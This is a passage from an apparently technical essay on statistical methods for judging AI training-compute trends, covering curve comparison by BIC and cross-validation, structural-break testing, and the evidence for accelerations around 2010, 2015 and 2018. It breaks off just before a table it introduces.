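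Nagy and colleagues fitted kinked, double exponential and hyperbolic curves to real data. The curves lay close together over the whole historical record but diverged widely afterwards. The researchers could reject the simple exponential in all six cases, but the differences between the other curves were too small to rank them. The dates at which the hyperbolas became infinite were too uncertain to be meaningful.

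More recently, the organisation METR has measured how long a task AI systems can complete, counted in the time a person would need. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, fitted four curves to these measurements, and all four matched the past about equally well. With steady exponential growth, AI systems would have an even chance of completing a 125-year task by July 2032, on the average estimate. With a quadratic curve, the date was December 2029. Adding older models to the data introduced a visible kink that a single smooth trend fitted poorly.

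The same reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The method starts with an assumed range for that date, then narrows or shifts it based on the data. The data barely changed the range, so any date the curve gave would have come from the analyst's assumption.

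## How a fit is chosen and where the method can mislead

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data more closely, partly because it can bend towards points that are high or low by chance. Analysts therefore need a rule for when a closer fit justifies a more complicated curve. The fullest published comparison of curves for training compute is in an appendix to Epoch AI's 2024 update.

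### The 2024 comparison, step by step

Epoch AI compared four curves: the simple, kinked and discontinuous exponentials, and the hyperbola. The procedure had five steps:

1. Fit each curve to the logarithm of training compute.
2. For the two curves with a break, try the possible break points and keep the one with the lowest score on the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). Ignore any break point that leaves fewer than ten models on one side.
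3. Compare each curve's BIC with that of the simple exponential, and run a chi-squared test of whether the closer fit could be due to chance.
4. Measure each curve's prediction error by ten-fold cross-validation.
5. Repeat the comparison on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the data.

The formula for the BIC is

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the data would be if the fitted curve were true. Lower is better. A closer fit raises L and so lowers the BIC, while each additional parameter raises the BIC by ln n.

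Epoch AI's data had 333 notable models since 2010, so an extra parameter added ln 333, or 5.81, to a fit's score. The simple exponential scored 1,351.86. The hyperbola, which has one more parameter, scored 1,354.54, or 2.68 worse, so its closer fit must have lowered its score by 3.13. It reduced the average squared error by about 0.9%, but needed a reduction of 1.7% to match the exponential's score. The chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.077, which means that if growth had been a simple exponential, a useless extra parameter would still have improved the fit at least this much about 8% of the time.

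In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the models at random into ten groups, fits the curve to nine of them, predicts the tenth, and repeats this for each group. The method has no explicit penalty for parameters, but parameters that only fit noise in the data make these predictions worse. Here the hyperbola came out slightly ahead, with a mean squared error of 3.24 against 3.27 for the simple exponential. The square root of each error is about 1.8, so both curves typically missed a left-out model by about 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOM). That is a factor of 63 for the hyperbola and 64 for the simple exponential.

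BIC and cross-validation disagree because they penalise complexity differently. In large samples, cross-validation works roughly like a penalty of 2 per parameter. The hyperbola's improvement of 3.13 is more than 2 but less than BIC's penalty of 5.81, so it scores better under cross-validation and worse under BIC.

The bootstrap checks how much such results depend on the particular models in the dataset. Each sample has 333 models drawn at random, with replacement, from the original 333, so some models appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The hyperbola had the lower BIC in 24% of the samples.

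### What a near-tie means

A BIC difference of 2.68 corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the simple exponential, for someone who thought the two curves equally likely beforehand. On the scale Lohn uses, this is weak evidence against the hyperbola, since a difference below 2 is insignificant, 2 to 5 is weak evidence, and 5 to 10 is strong. The 24% figure measures how easily a slightly different set of models would have reversed the ranking, not the probability that growth was hyperbolic.

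Collecting more models of the same kind wouldn't quickly show which fit is better. If twice as many models showed the same pattern, the improvement in fit would double to about 6.3, but the penalty would rise to 6.5, so the fits would still be tied. Epoch AI still cites the 2024 comparison to justify its newer straight-line fit to 428 models.

The hyperbola may also have scored worse than it should have. A hyperbola can match a simple exponential arbitrarily closely, so its one extra parameter should make its score at most 5.81 worse. In Epoch AI's bootstrap samples, the 90% range for the difference ran from 4.28 better to 8.55 worse, so in some samples the fitted hyperbola was further from the data than the exponential. Either Epoch AI restricted the curve, or the fitting routine sometimes stopped before it found the best fit.

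Bootstrap samples favour flexible curves. A model that appears three times in a sample counts as three separate models, and a flexible curve can bend towards it. The discontinuous exponential, which has the most parameters of the four curves, scored 9.47 worse than the simple exponential on the real data, but the 90% range for that gap across the samples ended at 8.96. The share of samples in which a complicated curve scores best therefore probably overstates the evidence for it.

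### Searching for the break date

Fitting the kinked and discontinuous curves involves searching for the best break date, which creates a further problem that economists have studied for decades. The hyperbola has no break point, so this problem doesn't affect it.

The classic test for a break, the Chow test, compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after a given date. It works if the analyst picks the date without looking at the data, for example because a new chip came out then. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the best has in effect run many tests and reported only the strongest result, which will often look significant even in data with no break.

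Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large the best result tends to be by chance. The standard tables don't apply, because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break. Hansen's lecture notes *Structural Breaks* (2012) give the corrected threshold for a change in one parameter as 12.2 at the 1% level. The threshold would be 6.6 if the date were fixed in advance.

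Hansen's main example is a seven-parameter forecasting equation for US GDP from 1960 to 2011. The best break date gave a test statistic of 27. If Hansen had fixed the date in advance, the p-value would have been about 0.0003. With Andrews's correction, it was 0.008. Hansen then simulated data without a break to allow for the small sample, and the p-value rose to 0.106, which is not statistically significant.

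Analysts of training compute have used the ordinary tests. Lohn's kinked curve for near-record models beat a straight line by 32 BIC points, and he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million. His calculation penalises the extra parameters but makes no separate allowance for the search. The search alone can't explain a margin of 32, but the margins for all notable models are small enough for the search to matter.

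One simple remedy is to count a break date as more than one parameter. Epoch AI seems to have done this, perhaps unintentionally. Its published BIC scores and p-values agree only if the kinked curve is counted as having three more parameters than the simple exponential, although a kink adds only two, a slope and a date. With two extra parameters, the kinked curve's BIC would have been only 0.4 worse than the simple exponential's, a smaller gap than the hyperbola's.

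Even the corrected tables may not suit a compute trend. Andrews's thresholds assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the period, but here the explanatory variable is the date, which only increases. Casini and Perron (2018), in their review *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain that trends often need their own formulas. They also describe Bai and Perron's method for several breaks, which chooses all the break dates together to minimise the total squared error. Finding the breaks one at a time is quicker and works for many kinds of data, but it can fail for breaks in a linear trend, which is how eras appear on a logarithmic chart.

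Simulation avoids most of these difficulties. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used it on a related series tracking how well 17 AI models design machine-learning experiments compared with human experts. They tried a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side, then ran the same search on 3,000 simulated series with no break. They found a clear break in the models' efficiency in using compute in December 2025 (p < 0.001), but no clear break in their final scores (p = 0.12 at the best date). An ordinary test at that date would have given a p-value of about 0.008 and suggested a second break. Neither Epoch AI nor Lohn reports a test of this kind for training compute.

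Even a real break can be hard to date. Jaffe and Sherburn re-estimated the date in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples and got the original day in only 48% of them. Hansen used two methods to calculate a 90% range for the break date in the GDP equation, and one gave a range of three years while the other gave thirty.

The minimum segment length also affects the result. Hansen recommends leaving at least 15% of the data on each side of a break, which would be 50 of the 333 notable models. With a minimum of ten models, the break can fall so late that the last segment covers only a few months and can have almost any slope. In Epoch AI's bootstrap samples, the growth rate after the kink had a 90% range from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. A larger minimum would prevent this, but it would also make it impossible to find recent breaks, which forecasters care about most.

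### Many kinks in place of one bend

No test for a break can show by itself that a change was abrupt. Andrews proved that his tests can detect any departure from constant parameters, including a gradual one. If an analyst then fits only straight-line segments, the gradual change will appear as a series of eras.

The imaginary history in which growth rises steadily from 0.1 OOM a year in 1950 to 0.7 in 2025 shows how this happens. Suppose models are spread evenly over those years, with a typical scatter of 1.8 OOM around the curve, and an analyst uses BIC to decide how many separate straight lines to fit. On average, the analyst will find two eras with 100 models, three with 500 and four with 4,000. Each added line improves the fit, but the dates dividing the eras have no significance, and the number of eras depends on how much data the analyst has. A quadratic would describe the same history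 with three parameters at any sample size.

The natural remedy is a smooth-transition model, which has a parameter for how long the change in growth rate takes. If the estimated duration is clearly above zero, the change was gradual. Robin Hanson fitted a model of this kind to world output by combining exponentials, but neither Epoch AI nor Lohn fitted one to training compute.

The scatter in the data would make it difficult to tell the kinked curve from the sum of two exponentials. The gap between them is widest around 2010, at 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the scatter is 1.8 orders of magnitude. Detecting a gap that small takes about 144 models from that period, and Sevilla and colleagues had seven.

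### Models that are not independent

BIC, the chi-squared test and the ordinary bootstrap all assume that each AI model is an independent data point, but many are not. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes three versions of Nvidia's NVLM that were released on the same day and have the same compute estimate. It also includes Google's PaLM and three further-trained versions of it, all four with estimates of 2.5 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

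Repeats like these make any pattern in the data look better supported than it is. If every notable model appeared twice, the hyperbola's improvement in fit would double and the penalty for its extra parameter would hardly change, even though the data would contain no new information. A few near-duplicates among 428 models do little harm. The problem is more serious in a running top ten, where each model's place depends on the models before it, so one burst of large projects raises the compute needed to enter the list for years afterward.

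The selection also gets stricter as the field grows. Epoch AI's list has five models from 2010 and about 60 from 2021. Most models can enter a running top ten when there are five a year, but only those far above the average can when there are 60. The series therefore starts close to the typical model and moves towards exceptional ones, which adds to growth in the early years. Because this effect then fades, a running top ten could show a slowdown even if compute had grown at a constant rate.

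An analyst could check for this by simulating many histories with constant growth, taking the running top ten from each, and counting how often a break as large as the one in the actual data appears. Neither Epoch AI nor Lohn reports this check. Until someone does it, large BIC margins in these series are less conclusive than they would be for independent data.

### Filling gaps and forecasting

Ten-fold cross-validation mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps in the data. If it leaves out a model from 2016, plenty of models from 2015 and 2017 remain, and any reasonable curve through those will predict the missing model's training compute about equally well. The candidate curves differ most after the end of the data, where random cross-validation can't test them.

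Holding out the latest years is a better test for forecasting. Epoch AI did this informally in 2024, using only data from before GPT-3's release in mid-2020. Compute had grown 3.2x a year among notable models and 6.9x among frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, growth at those rates would have reached between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time of GPT-4, whose estimated compute of 2 × 10²⁵ is within that range. But Epoch AI tested only the simple exponential, and the range is wide enough to include most of the other curves.

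The same figures are weak evidence of acceleration. The growth rate for notable models was 3.2x a year with data up to June 2020 and 4.1x with data up to May 2024, so most of the later models must lie above the line fitted to the earlier data. A hold-out test would show whether an accelerating curve fitted in 2020 would have predicted those models better than the line did. Even if it would have, a change in the mix of models could be the reason.

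Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a more systematic version of the test to AI capabilities. It fits eight curves to the data up to a certain date and measures how well each predicts what came later, mainly over the following six months. It then adds the next observation and repeats the process. The method would work for training compute with little change, but a six-month forecast would be too short. A gentle acceleration and a straight line differ by a factor of only about 1.3 after five years, while individual notable models deviate from the trend by a factor of 60.

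### The choice of curves

Comparing fits shows only which of the included curves fits best, and the 2024 comparison left out the quadratic and the double exponential. When Epoch AI later broke down compute growth into chip speed, number of chips and training time, it assumed that growth was exponential. It tested whether its results changed with the starting year or the number of top models, but did not test other curve shapes.

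Two analyses of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, show how much the choice of candidate curves can matter. Epoch AI reported that progress on the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. In a post on the index's method, it acknowledged that its search for accelerations assumed a single break point and that real ones "might be more continuous". The 2026 comparison later compared eight curves for the same index. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, fit best, but several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well. Both analyses found that progress had sped up, but the precise date in the first depended on the assumption of a single break point.

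Comparing more curves also makes the fit less reliable, because the best of eight will look better than it is, just as the best of many break dates does. Epoch AI therefore named a group of leading curves for each measure instead of a single winner. It removed observations one at a time, or in blocks for daily data, and included a curve in the group if it beat the overall best in at least 5% of these trials.

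## The change in growth around 2010

In every account that divides training compute into eras by growth rate, growth speeds up around 2010. Sevilla and colleagues measured the change by fitting one straight line to the models before a boundary and another to the models after it. They did this for two boundaries, the start of 2010 and the start of 2012.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
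|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2 to 31.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| 1952 to 2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6 to 25.0 |
| 2012 to 2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.7 |

When the data are split at 2010, growth rises nearly fourfold, from 0.17 OOM a year to 0.65. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. The closest ends of the two intervals are doubling times of 16.2 months before 2010 and 6.2 months afterwards, and even with those values, growth became 2.6 times as fast.

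Errors in the early compute estimates couldn't explain the change in growth either. OpenAI, which saw a similar change in 2012, aimed to get its figures for older systems right only to within an order of magnitude. But the early trend line rises by almost ten orders of magnitude, so an error of that size at either end would change its slope by only about a tenth.

The change also appears among record-setting models. Training compute doubled every 19.9 months across the ten pre-2009 records that Sevilla and colleagues found, and every 7.2 months across the seven from 2009 to 2016. These samples are very small, but the intervals for the two doubling times (14.4 to 30.4 months and 3.1 to 11.9 months) don't overlap.

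### Why stable slopes do not fix a date

Moving the boundary from 2010 to 2012 shortens the early doubling time by less than two months and lengthens the later one by 0.1 months. The two growth rates are therefore fairly reliable, but this comparison gives little information about when the change happened. Only seven models come from 2010 and 2011, and removing seven models out of 98 hardly affects a trend line.

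The boundary could move much further with little effect on the later slope. For models from 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 6.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 10.0 that includes the 5.6 months for the whole period. Nobody thinks fast growth began in 2016, but any long enough stretch of a steady trend has roughly the same slope, so the slope can't show when the trend began.

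The heights of the lines are more informative. If compute didn't jump, the growth rate changed where the early line meets the later one. The published lines, extended towards each other, meet between 2008 and 2010, depending on which pair is used. But a tenfold error in the height of either line would move the meeting point by about two years. The early line could easily be wrong by that much in 2010, because it is fitted to 19 models that typically lie a factor of about 30 above or below it.

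The seven models from 2010 and 2011 somewhat support the earlier boundary. The line for 1952 to 2009 ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and two more years at the same slope would take it to about 4 × 10¹⁴. When Sevilla and colleagues included the seven models, the line ended at 3 × 10¹⁵. Most of the seven must therefore lie well above the old trend, as they would if faster growth had started by 2010. But the data are so scattered that the high values could also be due to chance.

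### The historical grounds for 2010 and 2012

Sevilla and colleagues wrote that it was unclear when the Deep Learning Era began, and they chose 2010 mainly on historical grounds. The usual date is 2012, when AlexNet, a large neural network trained on GPUs, won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues argue that earlier systems already had some or all of the features that made AlexNet stand out:

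- **Size and depth.** Models at least as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s. By 2010 researchers had built networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.
- **Graphics processors.** Researchers had described the value of GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and had trained image-processing networks on them by 2006. In 2009 a group used them to train a network with 100 million parameters.
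- **Performance.** Neural networks had already beaten the best earlier results on handwritten digits and on a speech-recognition task based on the *Wall Street Journal*. They had also won a competition to recognise traffic signs.

They also cite speech recognition, where opinion changed before AlexNet. A 2009 workshop proposed deep networks as a way past the field's main obstacles, and by early 2012 this had become the dominant view.

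OpenAI argues for 2012 because, in its account, few machine-learning researchers used GPUs before then, and the large training runs of the following years would have been hard to carry out without them. Sevilla and colleagues say that training large models on GPUs was already common by 2010. A count of how many researchers used GPUs would settle the disagreement, but neither group made one.

The examples in the 2022 paper are better evidence that the methods existed than that they were widespread. A handful of GPU-trained networks would barely affect the compute of a typical notable model. The date when growth changed therefore depends more on when most leading projects adopted GPUs than on when someone first tried them, which favours a date somewhat later than the earliest examples.

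All of this evidence is about the spread of deep learning and bears only indirectly on the growth rate of compute. That spread was gradual. Researchers recognised the value of GPUs in 2005, speech recognition changed direction between 2009 and 2012, and image recognition did so after AlexNet. If the adoption of deep learning caused the faster growth, the growth rate probably also rose over several years, and it matters little whether the change is dated to 2010 or 2012.

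### The case for smooth acceleration

Sevilla and colleagues found no noticeable discontinuity at the transition. People who doubt that there was a break can cite this finding, but it is consistent with both a smooth curve and a kinked one. They can also argue that there are too few early models to rule out a curve that was already bending upwards in the 1980s or 1990s.

The history of computing provides a stronger argument for continuous acceleration. Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as computers improved. If computers had been improving faster and faster for a century, training compute could have accelerated with them, without anything special happening around 2010.

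Kurzweil made the best-known claim of this kind in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a logarithmic chart and got a line that curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He argued that this happened because better computers help engineers design the next ones, and because spending on computing also grows exponentially.

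Kurzweil's formula for the trend is a double exponential:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The growth rate in Kurzweil's formula doubles about every 57 years. The formula fits at least one later dataset reasonably well. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Muehlhauser and Rieber, extended a record of computing per dollar to 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, their figures rise by 14.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) between 1940 and 2014, about 3.5 of them after 2000. That is 0.18 OOM a year before 2000 and 0.25 afterwards, compared with 0.18 and 0.27 from Kurzweil's formula.

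However, growth in the formula accelerates much too slowly to explain the change in training compute. The formula gives average growth of 0.20 OOM a year from 1952 to 2010, close to the 0.17 for training compute, and 0.30 from 2010 to 2022. If training compute had followed Kurzweil's curve, its growth rate would have risen by about half, but it nearly quadrupled. Something else must account for most of the change, and growth in spending is the obvious candidate.

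### A break or a curve in the history of computing

Other researchers have also found that computing sped up over the long run, but they disagree about the shape of the acceleration. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of standard computing tasks from 1850 to 2006, starting with arithmetic by hand. He tested for a change in the trend and found that 1944 fit best, though he couldn't rule out nearby years. He then estimated a separate rate for each decade or so. The table shows his rates as doubling times.

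| Period | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | More than 100 years |
| 1945 to 1955 | 18 months |
| 1955 to 1965 | 20 months |
| 1965 to 1975 | 23 months |
| 1975 to 1985 | 39 months |
| 1985 to 1995 | 11 months |
| 1995 to 2006 | 14 months |

The largest acceleration in this record came before anyone had trained a machine-learning model. Over the years relevant to training compute, progress slowed for four decades, sped up more than threefold around 1985, and then slowed slightly. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slow period in the 1960s and 1970s. Another of his methods dates it somewhat differently, but neither version looks like a growth rate that rises a little every year.

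Nordhaus and Kurzweil nevertheless agree fairly well about the average rates. Nordhaus's figures imply a doubling time of about 22 months from 1945 to 1980 and about 13 months after 1980, while Kurzweil's doubling time falls from two years to one. They differ mostly in how they describe the change in rate. Kurzweil draws one curve through the whole century, while Nordhaus allows the slope to change every ten years.

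Nagy and colleagues are closer to Kurzweil's view. They declined to treat their fitted break points as technological revolutions, and contrasted this with Nordhaus's reading of the 1940s. But these studies don't independently confirm one another. AI Impacts notes that Nagy and colleagues' computing data came largely from the roboticist Hans Moravec, as did much of Nordhaus's.

Kurzweil's explanation also includes eras. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), he describes each technology, such as vacuum tubes or transistors, as following an S-curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. A new technology then takes over, and the smooth trend is the combined effect of many such curves. On this view, growth can accelerate smoothly over a century and still show distinct stages over a few decades.

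More recent studies of computing give little support to acceleration after 2010. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and found that costs were still falling quickly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. They allowed the trend to change in 2005, shortly after engineers lost the ability to shrink transistors without increasing the power used per unit of chip area, and in 2015, a date chosen mainly for even spacing. The peer-reviewed version, *21st century progress in computing*, dates the slowdown from 2010 instead. The slowdown is probably real, but it is hard to date, as is the acceleration in training compute.

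Most of Coyle and Hampton's performance data come from general-purpose server processors, whereas developers train AI on GPUs and similar chips, so the slowdown may not apply fully to AI. But they also considered GPUs and cloud computing, and concluded that these had helped continue the long-run fall in costs. They didn't find a sudden improvement around 2010 that could have made training compute grow four times as fast.

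### Growth between 1952 and 2010

If training compute has been accelerating all along, its growth rate should have risen within the early period. Sevilla and colleagues published only one growth rate for that period, not separate rates for each half. OpenAI found that the AI winters made little difference, which suggests a fairly steady trend. But that finding rests on ten estimates that may each be wrong by a factor of ten, so it can't rule out a gradual acceleration.

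The data on 19 models in the 2022 paper don't rule out a change in growth between 1952 and 2009 either. If the models were spread evenly over that period and an analyst fitted a separate line to each half, the scatter implied by the published fit would give the difference between the two slopes a margin of error of about 0.17 OOM a year, as large as the average growth rate. The growth rate could therefore have doubled partway through the period without the change being distinguishable from noise.

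How much acceleration this allows depends on the curve. Kurzweil's formula predicts that growth was only 0.07 OOM a year faster in the second half, far too little to detect. The hyperbola drawn earlier through three anchor points predicts a difference of 0.12, which would also be hard to detect. The double exponential through the same points predicts a difference of about 0.21, which even a sample of 19 models has a reasonable chance of revealing. The quadratic, in which compute falls in the 1950s and 1960s, predicts a difference of more than 0.4 and is the easiest to reject.

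The early data therefore fit both steady growth and moderate acceleration. Steady growth is a sensible default because it is the simpler description, but the data are too sparse to count as evidence that growth was constant for 58 years.

### Growth since 2010

The years since 2010 are a better test because they have far more models. A smooth curve that bends sharply enough to explain the change around 2010 should keep bending afterwards. On the double exponential through the three anchors, for example, compute doubles every 6.0 months on average from 2010 to 2016 and every 4.4 months from 2016 to 2022.

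Sevilla and colleagues found doubling times of 5.3 months for the first of these periods and 6.7 months for the second. The intervals are wide (3.9 to 8.5 months and 4.9 to 10.0), so growth may not have slowed. But the hyperbola's prediction of 4.4 months lies outside the second interval. The error is much larger by 2026, when the same curve predicts growth of about 14x a year, compared with the 4x to 6x that Epoch AI now gives for frontier language models.

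In its 2024 update, Epoch AI separately estimated growth between February 2022 and May 2024 and found that the compute of notable models grew about 4.4x a year, close to the earlier rate. This is only weak evidence of steady growth, because the 90% interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x and two years of data can reveal only a very large change.

There are also signs of a gentler acceleration. The growth rate fitted to notable models since 2010 has risen as newer data came in, from 3.2x a year in mid-2020 to 4.7x in Epoch AI's latest fit, though changes in which models count as notable could also explain the rise. For frontier models, however, there is evidence that growth slowed around 2018.

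Even if growth has accelerated gently since 2010, the whole history would still not fit one smooth process. In logarithmic terms, the rise from 3.2x to 4.7x is an increase of about a third in the estimated growth rate, while the rate nearly quadrupled around 2010. The growth rate must therefore have risen much faster around 2010 than it has since. This favours a change concentrated in those years, either all at once or over several years, as in the sum of two exponentials.

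### The missing comparison over the full period

None of the main published studies of training compute formally compares discrete eras with smooth acceleration over all seventy years. OpenAI judged from a chart that there were two eras. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate straight lines on either side of a boundary but did not test a smooth curve against them. Epoch AI did test one in 2024, but only on models from 2010 onwards, so that test cannot show whether growth changed abruptly in 2010.

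A full comparison would need to add the double exponential and a smooth transition between two steady rates to the four curves from the 2024 update. Even finding that the data can't distinguish a one-year transition from a ten-year one would be useful.

The analyst would also have to account for the small share of models from before 2010. An ordinary fit would depend mostly on the recent models, so the curve with the best overall score could still be badly wrong about the 1970s. Reporting the errors for the early decades separately would reveal this. Estimating the compute of more of the early systems in Epoch AI's database would also help.

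The closest thing to such a comparison is the work of Nagy and colleagues on computing and other information technologies. They used only record-breaking performances, and allowed for the tendency of neighbouring records to lie on the same side of the trend. A kinked exponential scored better than a hyperbola on five of their six data series, and a double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four, but the margins were too small to rank the curves with any confidence. Training compute has an advantage over those series because hundreds of models have appeared since the proposed break. Curves that would have been indistinguishable in 2010 have since diverged widely, and those that accelerate fast enough to fit the data without a concentrated change around 2010 give far too much compute for later models.

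## Proposed breaks after 2010 and how they depend on the analyst's choices

Researchers have proposed three breaks in the trend after 2010: a separate group of very large models that appeared in late 2015, a slowdown among the largest models around 2018, and a slowdown among the largest language models in mid-2020. All three depend far more on which models the analyst includes than the break around 2010 does.

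### The large-scale models of late 2015

Sevilla and colleagues start their Large-Scale Era in September 2015, with the first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo. They count 16 large-scale models from then until early 2022, and find that training compute for these models doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1). Training compute for other models grew at about the same pace as before, doubling every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards.

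The estimated doubling times don't depend much on the Z-score threshold that separates large-scale models from ordinary ones. With a threshold of 0.76, the training compute of large-scale models from 2016 to 2022 doubles every 10.3 months, with an interval of 7.6 to 21.9 months. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 raises the doubling time to 11.6 months for large-scale models and from 6.0 to 6.7 months for ordinary ones. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty. But this stability doesn't show that there are two distinct groups, because if an analyst split a single growing population at some height above its average, the doubling times of the two parts could also change little when the split moved.

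The unbroken main trend is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Sevilla and colleagues removed the large models only from 2016 onwards. The line for 2010 to 2016 ends at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the line for ordinary models starts at the same level in 2016, whereas a line through all the models from 2016 onwards starts at 10¹⁹. In a normal distribution, dropping every value more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average lowers the average by 0.39 standard deviations. Models from 2016 to 2022 scatter by about 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) around their trend, so removing the top ones should lower the line about threefold, and it did. This would have happened even if the large models were just the upper end of one population. If they stay in, the line rises threefold in 2016, but with only 20 models before that date, a rise of that size could easily be chance.

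Sevilla and colleagues wrote that "there is room for alternative interpretations of the data", and in their summary of the paper they raised the possibility that the large-scale trend was noise. Their better argument for the trend was that companies seemed to have begun spending much more than earlier trends would have suggested. They cited rough estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for the StarCraft program AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. They said that without inside knowledge they couldn't tell whether these projects were a new category or the continuation of a trend.

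Later models have not followed the large-scale trend. If it had continued at the 10.7-month doubling time of the 19 large-scale models from 2016 on, it would have reached about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, 15 times higher. Sevilla and colleagues had suspected that the slow growth of large-scale models might be noise, and this suggests they were right, or at least that the slow growth didn't last. When Epoch AI applied the old Z-score rule to its larger dataset in 2024, it found that large-scale models grew by 3.7x a year between 2010 and 2024, compared with about 2.3x for 2016 to 2022 in the 2022 paper.

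Newer data also make the start of the era less distinct. In the 2022 paper, the line fitted to record-setting models reaches only 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by 2016, and the next line starts at 10²¹ or higher, a jump of more than 300-fold. But Epoch AI's current list of notable models has 53 entries for 2010 to 2015, compared with 20 in the 2022 paper. One of the 53 is SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014 with an estimated 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The first AlphaGo, ten months later, used only about 1.3 times as much.

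Epoch AI has also changed the meaning of "large-scale" in its database since 2022. The term now covers any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold that some AI regulations use. On current estimates, the first notable model to pass it was AlphaStar in October 2019, so an era of large-scale models under this definition would begin four years later than the original one.

### Two explanations of the 3.4-month figure

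Sevilla and colleagues also used the large-scale group to explain why OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that compute doubled every 3.4 months, while their own estimate was close to six months. They fitted the trend in their own data again for OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, and for the years after it. The table gives the doubling times in months, with 95% intervals.

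| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
| Ordinary | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |
| Large-scale (since September 2015) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

They used twice as many models as OpenAI and got nearly the same answer for the same years, so OpenAI's small sample wasn't the main problem. One reading they offered was that compute followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months after that. The other was that OpenAI had mixed two trends, and the large-scale models that appeared near the end of its period made its trend line steeper.

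They preferred the second reading because they thought that these projects reflected a drastic departure in funding and that two trends better predicted what happened after 2017. Alex Lyzhov had pointed out that OpenAI's trend failed after that year. But his observation counts only against a single trend with a constant growth rate, since a single trend that slowed down would also fit it.

The estimates only partly support the idea of mixed trends. Removing the large-scale models from OpenAI's period lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5. Keeping every model and extending the period to 2022 lengthens it to 5.7. The extra years therefore explain more of the disagreement than removing the large-scale models does, but the uncertainty intervals are too wide to be sure that either matters.

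In the table, compute doubles faster in each half of the period than over the whole period, both for all models and for ordinary models. This is possible only if the trend line drops between the two halves. For all models, the first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017 and the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, a 20-fold drop. For large-scale models, the drop is about 30-fold.

The drop is more plausibly explained by a few extreme models at the end of the first period, which tilt its trend line upwards, than by developers suddenly cutting their training runs to a twentieth of their former size. The obvious candidates are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from 2017. An unusually large model near the end of a series makes growth look faster, but once several more years of data arrive, the same model is near the middle or the beginning and makes later growth look slower.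 AlphaGo Zero was near the end of the series in OpenAI's 2018 analysis and probably made growth look too fast. In studies that look for a slowdown around 2018, it makes growth in the later years look too slow.

### The slowdown around 2018

Lohn published the first formal test of the slowdown. Among his near-record models, a line with a kink around 2017 fit better than a straight line, by 32 BIC points. He gave no growth rates for the periods before and after the kink.

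The AlphaGo models could have a large effect on this series. OpenAI's figure of 300,000 times AlexNet puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so later models would have needed a tenth of that, 1.4 × 10²², to qualify. The next notable model that large in Epoch AI's list is Nvidia's Megatron-BERT, from September 2019. A very high point in late 2017, followed by almost two years with no points, will tend to produce a kink there. Lohn doesn't mention leaving AlphaGo out.

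He also pointed to the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, of about 250, 500 and 1,000 days. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training compute grew about 700x a year from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 50x from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and 4.5x from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Growth slowed sharply, but GPT-1 was small by the standards of 2018, and most of the early growth came from OpenAI bringing the series up to the size of the largest models elsewhere.

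Epoch AI repeated the test in 2024 on a running top ten. It fitted the same four curves as for notable models, both with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The BIC column below gives the difference from a simple exponential, and negative numbers are better.

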